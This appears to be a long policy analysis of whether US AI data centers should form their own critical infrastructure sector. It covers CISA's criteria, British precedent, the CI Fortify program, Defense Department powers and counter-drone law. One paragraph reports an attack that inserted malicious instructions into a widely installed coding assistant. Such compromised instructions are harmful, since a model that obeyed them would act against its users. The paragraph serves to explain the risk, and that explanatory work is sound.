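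Security firms that commented after the hearing mostly liked the idea, with conditions. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that a label would help only if it produced clear ownership and a response plan that worked in a crisis. He said policymakers would be trading "substance for ceremony" if CISA lost capacity while data centers grew more important. Matt Wyckhouse, founder of Finite State, wanted owners to produce evidence of what technology they had installed and whether it had known weaknesses. His company sells security services, so it could profit from this.

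### A data center sector or an AI sector

The American Security Project proposes a sector for AI data centers alone, with DHS as the lead agency, acting through CISA. CISA would also head a permanent group in which the agencies for water, energy and communications would map how data centers depend on those services and rehearse together for attacks. The project probably chose CISA because this work spans sectors and CISA already coordinates across them. The president could create the sector by amending or replacing NSM-22.

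As an alternative, the think tank suggests that Congress pass H.R. 5927, which would extend the Defense Production Act to certain AI infrastructure projects. This would be a poor substitute, because powers over industrial production can help a company get a transformer sooner but don't make any agency responsible for the site's security.

To keep the sector small, the American Security Project borrows the threshold in Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up permits. That order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much harm an outage would cause. It would include a remote training campus that could stop for a week without the public noticing, and exclude an older, smaller site that serves hospitals.

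ARI wants a much wider sector. It would include AI models and the software for building them, the data centers and hardware that run them, the design and manufacture of specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. ARI favors this breadth because many products depend on a handful of models, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it, even if every data center were running normally.

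The report asks the president to name an "AI-specific" sector agency but does not say which. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that Jessica Maksimov, one of the report's two authors, would choose CISA because of its legal mission and its experience working with eight other sectors and coordinating across departments. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted a turf war over the role. SC Media noted that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

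CISA would not be in a strong position to compete for leadership of an AI sector. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the agency was absent from public discussions of a new White House group on AI's cybersecurity risks. Experts warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. They may be right, but if the White House leaves CISA out of this group, it seems unlikely to put the agency in charge of an AI sector. As of December 2026, the administration has not announced either kind of sector. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in September that government cannot protect every system equally and must concentrate on the worst potential consequences, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*. Setting priorities that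 way does not obviously require a new sector.

The narrower proposal is better suited to protecting buildings and their power supply. ARI's broader version would put chip factories, model developers and data center landlords under one agency, although they face different dangers and need different defenses. The advantage of ARI's version is that an agency concerned only with buildings would have little reason to look for stolen or altered models.

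### CISA's four tests

Congress told DHS in 2021 to review the list of sectors, and CISA responded by proposing a way to judge candidates. As ARI summarizes it, a new sector should meet four conditions:

- its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society;
- disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, or public health or safety;
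- existing rules, policies and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector;
- it would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation brings.

AI data centers come close to meeting the condition on common functions, since they all supply computing for AI and need power, cooling and fast connections. But they are hard to tell apart from other data centers. A cloud company may run a chatbot, a hospital's records and a bank's website in the same building, and it can change the mix without altering the building much. Montgomery's combined sector for data centers and cloud providers avoids this problem but gives up the focus on AI.

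The October 2025 Amazon outage and the Gulf strikes are good evidence that losing cloud data centers can have debilitating effects. The evidence is thinner for AI in particular. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" government uses of AI, in which the system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. ARI cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week.

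These figures measure how much people use AI, and both groups largely assume that heavy use means dependence. Neither shows what would happen if a particular data center stopped working, or whether the agencies could switch to another one or return to older methods for a few days. The assumption will become more reliable as AI agents take over work that staff no longer practice, but a case for designation today needs examples of services that could not continue without a particular data center.

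ARI's most striking example of shared risk is a July 2025 attack on an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. An attacker inserted malicious instructions into the assistant, and only an error in those instructions stopped them from running. The incident shows how far one compromised AI product can spread. It supports the wider sector ARI proposes more than a sector for data centers alone, because guards and spare transformers would not have prevented it.

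Supporters are also right that no federal agency sets general security rules for private AI data centers. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, protects government work but leaves out most commercial customers. However, CISA is already responsible for information technology and communications, and the leading proposals would put it in charge of the new sector too. The complaint must therefore be that CISA has neglected data centers or that its duties toward them are too vague. Montgomery's testimony offers some support for this. The latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015, years before the AI building boom. A new sector would need a new plan, but Congress could instead order CISA to update the old one, as Montgomery recommended.

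It is easier to show that coordination helps than that it requires a new sector. In 2018 DHS set up a task force on technology supply chains, which CISA led jointly with the coordinating councils for information technology and communications. The task force worked across both sectors without a new one. It expired in January 2026, and DHS had still not acted on it in April. Supporters of a new sector can fairly argue that a temporary body lasts only as long as someone renews it. A sector might last longer, although in 2025 DHS ended the legal framework for confidential council meetings in all sixteen existing sectors.

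### What designation would change in law

A president can add a sector by directive, or Congress can do so by statute. The 2021 act requires DHS to review the list at least every five years. DHS finished the last review in November 2021, so supporters now have a formal opportunity to make their case.

Designation would give a named lead agency the act's six duties for data centers. Under NSM-22, that agency would also write a risk plan for the sector every two years. CISA already has most of these responsibilities for data centers through the information technology sector. In practice, data centers would gain a separate plan and council, which would make it easier for Congress to see whether CISA was doing the work.

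Owners might also receive more help. According to Johnson, designated industries can get threat intelligence, security software and incident response, often for free. Smaller operators and landlords would probably gain more than large cloud companies, which can already ask CISA for much of this help and usually have bigger security teams than CISA could send.

Both reports predict that designation would bring data centers under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. CISA's proposed rule would already cover most companies above the small-business size limit in existing sectors, so a big cloud provider would have to report even without a new sector. Designation could settle whether the law covers a property firm that leases out powered data halls and doubts that it belongs to any existing sector. But the 2022 law defines its scope by the sectors in PPD-21, the directive that NSM-22 replaced,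 so a company in a sector created later could dispute whether the law applied to it. Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

Designating data centers as a new sector would not let CISA order a data center to change its defenses. *Securing the Stack* describes NSM-22 as giving each sector agency the authority to set minimum security requirements, but only Congress can grant that authority. The chemical industry, for example, has long been a designated sector, but CISA enforced security standards at high-risk chemical plants under a separate law. When Congress let that law expire in July 2023, CISA could no longer enforce the standards, even though the industry was still a designated sector.

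The American Security Project also links the lack of federal background checks for data center workers to the lack of a data center sector. The link is weak, because the information technology sector has no general requirement for background checks either.

### Space systems as a comparison

A candidate sector can meet much of CISA's framework and still be rejected, as space was. CISA raised the idea of a space sector in its 2021 review. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that continues the work of a congressional commission, recommended one, arguing that adversaries had attacked space systems and that other sectors relied on them. President Biden left space out of NSM-22 the following year. According to ARI, senior officials said a separate sector did not make sense because space was already so much a part of other sectors. They also thought the risks to the bioeconomy,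 another candidate, were not distinctive enough.

ARI argues that AI should get a different answer than space did because space already had regulators and AI's threats have no parallel elsewhere. The first reason does not address the officials' stated objection to a space sector. AI runs through other industries at least as much as satellites do, as ARI's examples from banks, power companies and government agencies show. The second reason is stronger, but the threats ARI lists are poisoned training data, stolen or copied models, and reliance on a few developers, which are mostly threats to models. Other industries already face the main physical threats to a data center, such as fire, sabotage and the loss of power or cooling.

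The space industry also organized without a designation. Visner testified that companies and universities founded his information-sharing center in 2019, and that it opened a watch center in 2023 and now has more than 120 members. Data center owners could organize the same way. But that would not fix the problem Montgomery sees in space, where federal responsibility is split among CISA, NASA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and others. He would make NASA the lead agency but leave military systems with the Pentagon and keep CISA involved in satellite communications, so three agencies would still share the work in his proposed sector. Visner also expects companies to offer cloud and data center services from orbit, which would put the same machines in both proposed sectors.

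### Britain's experience

The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to that category since space and defense in 2015. The government set up a team of officials to monitor threats to data centers and promised the industry priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, its technical authority on cyberattacks. The designation did not itself impose security duties on owners.

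In November 2025 the UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would regulate data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where a company runs the site only for itself. As introduced, the bill would require owners to manage security risks, give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours, and submit a full report within 72. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them. Fines could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

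Britain's designation of data centers may not have caused the move to regulate them about a year later. A Conservative government had consulted on security rules for data centers in December 2023, nine months before its Labour successor designated them. Both steps probably came from the same worry about how much the country relied on data centers, and the rules might have followed without the designation. Regulating is also easier in Britain, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills. An American president can designate a sector alone but needs Congress to create new powers over it.

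The British example does not yet show that designation makes data centers safer. No major attack has tested the new arrangements in public.

### Overlapping sectors and the fear of regulation

Critics say that a new sector would overlap with existing ones and confuse the companies in both. When opponents of a space sector made this point, Montgomery replied that this overlap was why space needed its own sector. His answer is persuasive where several agencies each handle part of a problem and none sees all of it. It is weaker for the overlap between information technology and communications, because CISA leads both sectors.

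The overlap with the energy sector is harder to resolve. A new sector would leave the Energy Department responsible for the grid, and CISA still could not give the department orders. ARI's definition might make the overlap worse, because it counts transmission and on-site generation that serve AI data centers as part of the AI sector. A gas plant built for one campus could then belong to two sectors and have two federal contacts. CISA and the Energy Department could agree on who handles such plants, but they would not need a new sector to do so.

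Montgomery said that designating space as a critical infrastructure sector was meant to organize the government, not to regulate the industry. Supporters of a data center or AI sector cannot say this as easily. The American Security Project wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish minimum cybersecurity standards for AI data centers. ARI wants Congress to direct CISA to work with companies on "enforceable" standards. Owners are therefore right to think that many supporters see designation as a step toward binding security rules.

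Creating a new sector need not bring binding federal rules. When DHS designated election systems as part of the government facilities sector in January 2017, state officials feared a federal takeover. The designation brought a coordinating council and free security help but imposed no binding rules on the states. For data centers, a new sector would give Congress a list of companies and an agency familiar with them, which would make rules easier to write. Owners who oppose all federal rules therefore have reason to resist a new sector, but those who expect rules eventually might prefer that the people writing them first learn how a data center works.

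## The case for protecting functions within existing sectors

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director since February 2026, does not think AI needs its own sector. He told an airport security conference that AI is a capability "generated and derived from" the services that critical infrastructure provides, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He said the data centers and communications networks that make AI work are "probably critical". But he wants CISA to look for the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would most harm public safety, the economy or national security, instead of sorting whole industries into critical and non-critical. On this view, a data center deserves federal attention when something essential depends on it, whether or not it runs AI.

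Andersen argues that CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, cannot help everyone. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports that in June he called for "ruthless prioritization" of risks. He had said in May that CISA was ranking the companies that own critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports that he also wanted a working group of agencies and operators to write "joint action plans" that took into account which networks adversaries had already entered.

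The strategy CISA released in October continues in this direction. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* that CISA will lead national work on securing superintelligence and quantum computing, which it treats as new technologies rather than industries. CISA will also help the White House build a National Risk Register to identify and quantify risks to infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Much of this is still a plan. CISA gave itself until late December 2026 to start reviewing its own services and until late April 2027 to explain how it will carry out the strategy.

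### Assets and functions

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes two ways of protecting infrastructure. Asset-centered protection means ranking important facilities and hardening the ones at the top. Function-centered protection means choosing a service, such as electricity or medical care, and finding ways to keep it going when some of its parts fail. Andersen would choose his "crown jewels," which sound like assets, by the harm their loss would do to the public. CISA cannot judge that harm without knowing which services depend on them. Federal programs have long mixed the two approaches.

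Planners had trouble identifying critical assets before DHS existed. In the Second World War, Allied planners struggled to identify the few factories whose destruction would cripple the Axis war economy, and the enemy often worked around the damage. In 2006 a task force advising DHS called the asset-centered approach "brittle", because the government could not protect every target and attackers could find ways past the defenses. If a service has several ways to run, an attacker gains less by destroying any one asset.

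Soon after Congress created CISA in 2018, the agency listed 55 "national critical functions", which include generating electricity, supplying water and providing medical care, but not AI. CISA defined these functions by the harm that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would cause, which is broader than the "incapacity or destruction" in the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. If someone tampered with an AI model so that it gave hospitals bad advice, the attack could corrupt medical care without damaging any servers. The broader definition therefore partly addresses ARI's concern about flawed models. Model theft is harder to fit under it, because services keep running after a theft.

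A function can depend heavily on a small site. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and automakers had to halt production temporarily. Someone compiling a national list of important facilities could easily have overlooked the station.

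### One service, ranked two ways

A hypothetical group of hospitals keeps its patient records in a large AI data center, along with the software its doctors use to read scans. A second data center in another town holds a live copy of the records and can take over within minutes. Both data centers get power from the same substation, and each has generator fuel for two days. The first gets its cooling water from a small public utility and stores enough for a day, while the second needs no outside water. The hospitals have their own power and water, but they reach both data centers over a single fiber route.

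The asset-centered ranking below is based on the kinds of harm that DHS has used since 2009 to choose assets for its classified list: deaths, economic loss, long evacuations and damage to national security. The function-centered ranking is based only on whether doctors can still open a patient's records.

| Component | Asset-centered rank | Function-centered rank |
|---|---|---|
| First data center | 1. Costs billions to rebuild and serves many other customers | 3. The second data center takes over within minutes |
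| Substation | 2. Its loss blacks out a town, and new transformers can take over a year to arrive | 2. Both data centers stop when their fuel runs out |
| Water supply | 3. Its loss leaves a small town without water | 4. The first data center has a day's reserve, and the second is unaffected |
| Fiber route | 4. A repair crew can usually fix a cut cable within days | 1. The hospitals lose both copies of the records at once |

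An official using the asset-centered ranking would start with guards and barriers at the data center, while one using the function-centered ranking would lay a second fiber cable along a different road, which would probably cost far less. The original route would then drop down the ranking, and the substation would become the most urgent problem. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point more generally, saying that planners who focus on functions treat an asset's importance as changing with circumstances.

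A careful analyst working from a list of assets could also find the weak fiber route. But DHS has relied on states to nominate assets, and several told government auditors that they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

Protecting functions requires even more information. A data center operator knows who its customers are but may have promised to keep their names confidential. The power company knows that one substation feeds two data centers, while the hospitals that use them may not know which buildings hold their records. Police1 describes a hypothetical exercise in which a data center faces a threat and an unexplained outage at the same time, and raises the question of who would know which services were affected. In many cases, probably nobody outside the data center company would know.

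The ranking also depends on the service chosen. For a bank with no backup site, the first data center would rank highest. A large cloud data center may have thousands of customers, so someone would have to combine many rankings to decide how much protection the building deserves.

A campus that only trains new models would rank low in importance to almost any service in use today. To protect it on national security grounds, the government would have to count model development as a function or treat the largest training sites as assets. Andersen's emphasis on consequences is compatible with either approach, but he has not publicly said which he would choose.

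### How CI Fortify works

CISA applied much of this thinking in CI Fortify, a program it launched on May 5, 2026, to help infrastructure operators keep essential services running during an international conflict. The program covers every sector, according to Collins (2026), *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber defense agency, published the original version, *CI Fortify*, in October 2025.

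CISA's CI Fortify program tells operators to expect that attackers in a conflict "will have some access to the OT [operational technology] network", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators should also assume that they cannot rely on telephone service, the internet, vendors or their own suppliers. The Volt Typhoon intrusions make the first assumption reasonable. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* supports the second with the example of Itron, which supplies technology to utilities in more than 100 countries and disclosed that attackers had reached its internal systems.

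Operators first identify their critical customers and decide how much service each one needs. *CI Fortify* (2026), the more detailed guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued with CISA and other allies in July, gives military infrastructure and "lifeline services" as examples of critical customers. An electric utility might set its service target in megawatts, and a water utility in millions of gallons a day.

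Next, operators work out the smallest set of equipment that can meet those targets. Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, called this a "minimum viable set of operations", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. A utility might decide that it can do without its billing system for a month but always needs the controls at two substations.

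Operators then prepare to isolate that equipment from business networks and outside companies while it keeps delivering the service. CISA wants them to be able to run safely this way for weeks to months, TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports. Operators can isolate the equipment in stages. In the July guidance, a fictional transmission company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, later cuts the links to its office network, and finally disconnects completely. Managers decide in advance what would trigger each stage. CISA recommends that operators also watch for advice from CISA and their sector agency on when to isolate, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*.

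If isolation fails, operators fall back on recovery. To prepare, they document their systems, back up important files, and practice replacing broken components or running equipment by hand. They also need to know which software must contact a vendor's licensing server before it will restart, because that server may be unreachable. In September, CISA was still assessing how well operators could do this and had not yet published detailed recovery advice.

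In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, head of Xage Security, says isolation "on its own is not enough" unless companies can also control what happens inside their networks. His company sells such controls, but his objection follows from CISA's own assumption that intruders are already inside. Disconnecting the network keeps them from sending new instructions but does not remove anything they left behind.

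Utilities also have much work left to do. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense wrote in POWER, a trade magazine, that most utilities are less isolated than they think. He describes what the program "requires", but CISA cannot compel a utility to follow it. The agencies that issued the July guidance say that even their "must" statements are only best practices.

CI Fortify suits a data center's power and cooling better than its servers. An operator can disconnect the chiller controls from the internet and keep them running, but a cloud service cannot serve its customers without the internet. For organizations that cannot isolate themselves completely, the July guidance recommends strengthening the boundaries around whatever must stay connected. It also recommends preventing anyone from controlling backup batteries and generators from a less important network, which is sensible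 for any data center.

### Whether an AI data center is a priority customer

CISA's guidance neither lists AI data centers among critical customers nor excludes them. The utility makes the first decision about whether to treat one as critical. A data center that runs emergency dispatch or military systems would have a strong claim to protection, because protecting it would protect those services. One that runs a popular chatbot would have a weaker claim, and a training campus would have the weakest, unless the government asked the utility to protect it.

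The size of large AI data centers weakens the case for giving any of them priority when power is short. A utility cut off from the rest of the grid may have little power to spare, and the electricity that one large AI data center uses could supply several hospitals, a water plant and thousands of homes. The utility could reasonably ask the data center to run on its own generators, but fuel might be scarce too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will compete for fuel, vendors and incident responders in a crisis. The utility could also supply a small part of the site's normal load to run the few systems that matter, but only if the operator had arranged to shut down the rest.

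Utilities are poorly placed to make this choice alone. They know how much power a data center draws but not what its computers are doing, which may change when a tenant moves out. The electric, water and telephone companies will each draw up their own list of critical customers. If the electric company puts a data center near the top and the water company leaves it off, the site may have power but no cooling. Matthew Springer, another CISA official, conceded in September that working through these relationships would "raise some hard issues" but said it was better to do so before a crisis.

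CISA could help by telling utilities which data centers support essential services. It has begun its assessments with infrastructure the military depends on, so a data center with defense work is more likely to get early attention than one serving hospitals. A cloud company that loses half its power must also choose which customers to keep online, and CI Fortify gives it a reason to decide in advance.

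### The biotechnology bills

Members of Congress have proposed a middle course for biotechnology, another industry that spans several sectors. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber defenses for biotech* (Starks, 2026) describes two bills introduced on September 24, 2026, by a bipartisan group: Senators Todd Young and Maggie Hassan and Representatives Ro Khanna, Stephanie Bice and Scott Peters. Two large medical companies, Boston Scientific and Amgen, had recently disclosed cyberattacks.

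One bill would direct DHS to plan how to protect biotechnology and biomanufacturing as critical infrastructure without creating a sector for them. DHS would identify the most important companies, contact them, and decide how to include their views in an update of the 2013 National Infrastructure Protection Plan, the government's general guide to protecting infrastructure. The other bill would extend critical infrastructure protection to systems that hold genetic sequences and sensitive biometric data. CISA would hold joint exercises with the industry and get new staff for the work.

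Congress could write a similar bill for data centers. It could order DHS to identify which data centers support essential services, work with the other agencies to map their power and water supplies and fiber connections, and report by a fixed date. This would preserve the existing sectors and give Congress one department to question if the work did not get done. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to drop than a CISA program.

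The biotechnology bills have limits as a model. As Starks describes them, they instruct DHS and CISA, so companies could still decline to take part. The sponsors also wanted progress on the national plan by the end of 2026, which was ambitious for bills introduced in late September. Biotechnology companies mainly need help protecting their own networks and data, whereas much of the danger to a data center comes from power or water systems that someone else owns.

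### Who would answer for the whole

The main objection to protecting functions is that nobody would be responsible for a whole function. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centers should keep operating through attacks and accidents. It also shares Representative Ogles's complaint that no federal agency is clearly in charge. CISA's work in the information technology sector partly addresses this complaint but doesn't settle who would lead the response to an attack.

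In the hospital example, CISA covers the data centers and the fiber, the Energy Department the substation, the Environmental Protection Agency the water utility, and the Department of Health and Human Services the hospitals. Any of them might notice that the records depend on a single fiber route, but none has a clear duty to get a second one built, and each could assume another was handling it. CISA's list of national critical functions does not solve this problem, because the agency uses it to guide analysis rather than to assign responsibility.

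Defenders of the existing sectors reply that a new sector would duplicate much of the existing sectors' work and do little to solve the hospital problem. The substation, the water utility and the hospitals would stay in their own sectors, and the new sector's lead agency, probably CISA, would still have to persuade the other three agencies.

Sector status also doesn't guarantee that an industry will organize itself. Food and agriculture has long been a designated sector, yet its information-sharing center closed in 2008 because too few companies used it. Food companies then shared threat information through a group inside the technology industry's center, which now also hosts a group for data center companies. Some observers thought this arrangement was inadequate for the threats the food companies faced, and in 2023 the group became a food and agriculture center, though it still operates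 under the technology center. According to CyberScoop, Andersen has also discussed setting up an information-sharing center for AI, which would not require a new sector.

The reply is persuasive against creating a sector, but it does not resolve the original objection. When agencies share a function, someone still has to notice tasks that belong to none of them and see that they get done. For each of the most important functions, the president or Congress could give that job to a named official who must report on what remains unfixed. A CISA official is the natural candidate where computing is involved, but under current law that official could urge, not order, the Energy Department or a fiber company to act.

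## The case for a larger Defense Department role

CISA can urge a utility to guard a substation but has no guards to send. The Defense Department has intelligence agencies, air defenses and fenced land with armed guards, and it buys computing from the companies that own many of the largest data centers. Supporters of a larger military role want the department to use those resources to protect data centers that do military work or that a foreign state might attack. Few analysts propose putting the department in charge of the whole industry.

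### Threats that companies cannot handle alone

A company can build fences and hire security engineers, but it cannot spy on a foreign military, shoot down a missile or threaten to retaliate. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats AI as an instrument of national power, like air power. In its model, each country builds up its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while its rival tries to degrade them. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone strikes as an example of degrading these resources by force. The model is qualitative and does not estimate the chance of an attack on US soil, but it gives a reason to protect a training campus even when no public service depends on it, because a rival might attack the campus to slow American AI development.

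A more concrete reason is that the military uses commercial computing. Since December 2022, the Defense Department has been able to buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Classified work runs in separate facilities, but some unclassified military work runs in the same buildings as ordinary customers' work. An attack on those buildings could slow a military operation, and the owner might not know which systems mattered most to the operation.

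Air defense and guarded land, which no civilian agency can supply on the same scale, make a stronger case for a larger Defense Department role than intelligence sharing does. Intelligence sharing alone does not require a larger military role, because DHS already sponsors security clearances for people who run critical infrastructure, and CISA can pass on warnings that NSA has declassified.

### What the department can do now

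The Defense Department is the sector agency for the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. A cloud company belongs to that sector when it does defense work. CISA's description of the sector leaves out commercial providers of power, communications and other utilities, even when the military relies on them. The department can therefore help a contractor protect a military system, but the power company supplying the building belongs to the Energy Department's sector.

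NSA offers free help to companies that hold defense contracts or handle the department's non-public information. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center blocks connections to known malicious sites, scans companies' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and shares threat intelligence. In 2023 NSA added an AI Security Center, which publishes guidance on running AI systems safely. All of this is voluntary, and a landlord whose tenant holds the defense contract may not qualify.

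Contracts give the department more control. Its standard terms require contractors to protect sensitive information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a certification program under which outside assessors check many contractors' security. Cloud providers must meet stricter requirements for more sensitive data, including limits on where they store it and who can access it. These terms apply only to companies that choose to work for the department, and only to the systems they use for that work.

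The military's cyber forces have a similarly narrow role. *Pulling the Thread*, an article about Army Cyber Command, explains that the command defends the Army's networks and, "when directed", networks outside the Defense Department. It does not defend private networks on its own initiative.

### Power lines that serve defense sites

In 2015, Congress created a legal category for the power supply of important defense sites. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy designate a facility that is critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. The outside equipment that serves the facility then becomes "defense critical electric infrastructure". In a declared grid emergency, the Secretary's orders can cover that equipment too. The facility's owner or operator pays the extra cost.

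This category can include local lines and substations that NERC's standards do not cover. The law does not require the military to own the facility, so a private data center could qualify. In Executive Order 14299, issued in May 2025, President Trump told the Energy Department to begin designating, where appropriate, AI data centers at its sites or operated in coordination with them. The department does not publish a list of designated facilities, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has designated any data centers.

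Designation does not give the Secretary a general power to set security rules in normal times. In December 2020 the Energy Department used separate emergency powers to bar utilities serving critical defense facilities from buying certain Chinese grid equipment. President Biden suspended the order on his first day in office, and the department revoked it three months later.

### Limits on soldiers at private sites

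The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Soldiers can guard a military base, but they ordinarily cannot patrol a commercial data center, searching visitors and arresting intruders. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, so a state could post them outside a threatened site if its own law allowed. Separate rules also let federal troops support civilian authorities in an emergency.

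Colonel Brian Bettis of U.S. Army North, which handles the Army's homeland defense work, told an energy security meeting in Dallas that the Defense Department was not the lead for protecting infrastructure, according to the U.S. Army. To change that, Congress would have to provide a larger budget and also decide what soldiers could do on private property, whether the owner could refuse them, and who would be liable if they shot the wrong person.

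### Who may disable a drone over a data center

The owner of a data center usually may not disable a drone flying over it, because federal aviation and communications laws generally bar private companies, including those that run critical infrastructure, from interfering with drones (CBS News, *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*). Guards can watch for a drone and call the police.

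Until recently the police could do little more. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, allows trained state and local officers to act against drones that pose a credible threat. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) quotes the section of the act that includes critical infrastructure among the things officers may protect. A data center that meets the federal definition of critical infrastructure should qualify, even though data centers are not a separate critical infrastructure sector.

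The Justice Department and DHS issued an interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026. It creates two levels of certification, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule*. Officers can earn the first level online, but the second requires hands-on training at an FBI center. An officer with only the first level cannot disable a drone, even in an emergency.

| Who | What they may do at a commercial data center |
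|---|---|
| Owner and private guards | Watch for drones and report them; generally may not jam, seize or shoot them down |
| State or local officers with first-level certification | Detect and track drones, and warn their operators |
| State or local officers with second-level certification | Disrupt, seize or disable a drone that poses a credible threat, using approved technology and coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
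| Justice Department and DHS | Disable drones during missions and at facilities that their own law covers; no standing duty to protect private data centers |
| Defense Department | Disable drones that threaten its own covered facilities, which do not ordinarily include commercial data centers |

Local agencies must report each action against a drone to the Justice Department and DHS within 48 hours, and their authority to take such action expires at the end of 2031 (Arellano, 2026, *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power To Block Drone Risks*). The two departments' own authority runs through 2028 (Route Fifty, 2026, *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority*).

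The new law helps only if a certified officer with the right equipment is close by. A drone could reach a building within minutes of being spotted, and many rural data centers depend on a small sheriff's office. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas has proposed letting trained private security staff disable drones at sites that DHS designates as high risk. His bill would authorize $250 million over five years for equipment. The designated sites must include nuclear plants, important substations and grid control centers. DHS could add data centers but would not have to. As of December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

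On November 9, 2026, the Transportation Department announced a process for testing and deploying counter-drone equipment without endangering aircraft. Five federal departments agreed to take part (Singsit, *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*, 2026). Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) notes that the announcement did not identify any new or imminent threat. The process should make it easier to choose equipment, but it does not make anyone responsible for placing that equipment at data centers.

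### Data centers on federal land

Building on federal land is one way around the limits on private property. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It began inviting proposals from developers that autumn and had hoped to have data centers running by the end of 2027. None is publicly known to be operating yet.

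Federal land makes a data center secure only if the lease includes security terms. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a public comment from Montgomery's think tank, FDD, urged the Energy Department to require such terms. Developers would have to list the software components in their systems, plan for a cyberattack and extreme weather, and show that they could run equipment by hand if its digital controls failed. The comment also favored secure on-site power plants, which would reduce dependence on the grid, though a gas plant would still need a pipeline to supply its fuel.

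The Defense Department is following the same approach. Executive Order 14318 directed it to find suitable land on military bases and lease it competitively. In October 2025 the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres at five bases. The Army says its own plans involve more than $1.3 billion in private investment, according to part of a Newsmax report reposted on a forum as *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (BenLurkin, 2026). The Army warned that a provision in the House's 2027 defense bill could jeopardize that investment by banning certain foreign-made components from data centers on the department's land.

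A commercial data center on a base benefits from the base's fence and guards, but it could also compete with the base for power in an emergency and give an enemy another reason to attack. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that House appropriators added language to their 2027 defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military installations. Some Democrats oppose using public land for data centers at all. Oregon's two senators sought a ban in November 2026 but did not get it into a Senate energy bill, according to Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs*.

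The administration's 2027 budget request also includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money would come through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Congress had not approved it by mid-November, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Government ownership would settle who is responsible for security inside the data centers, but utilities would still own the power lines outside.

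### Security standards for military AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies. It assigned the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in consultation with industry. As of December 2026, no finished standard appears to be public. The agencies may have written a classified one, but commercial developers could not easily use it to design an ordinary building.

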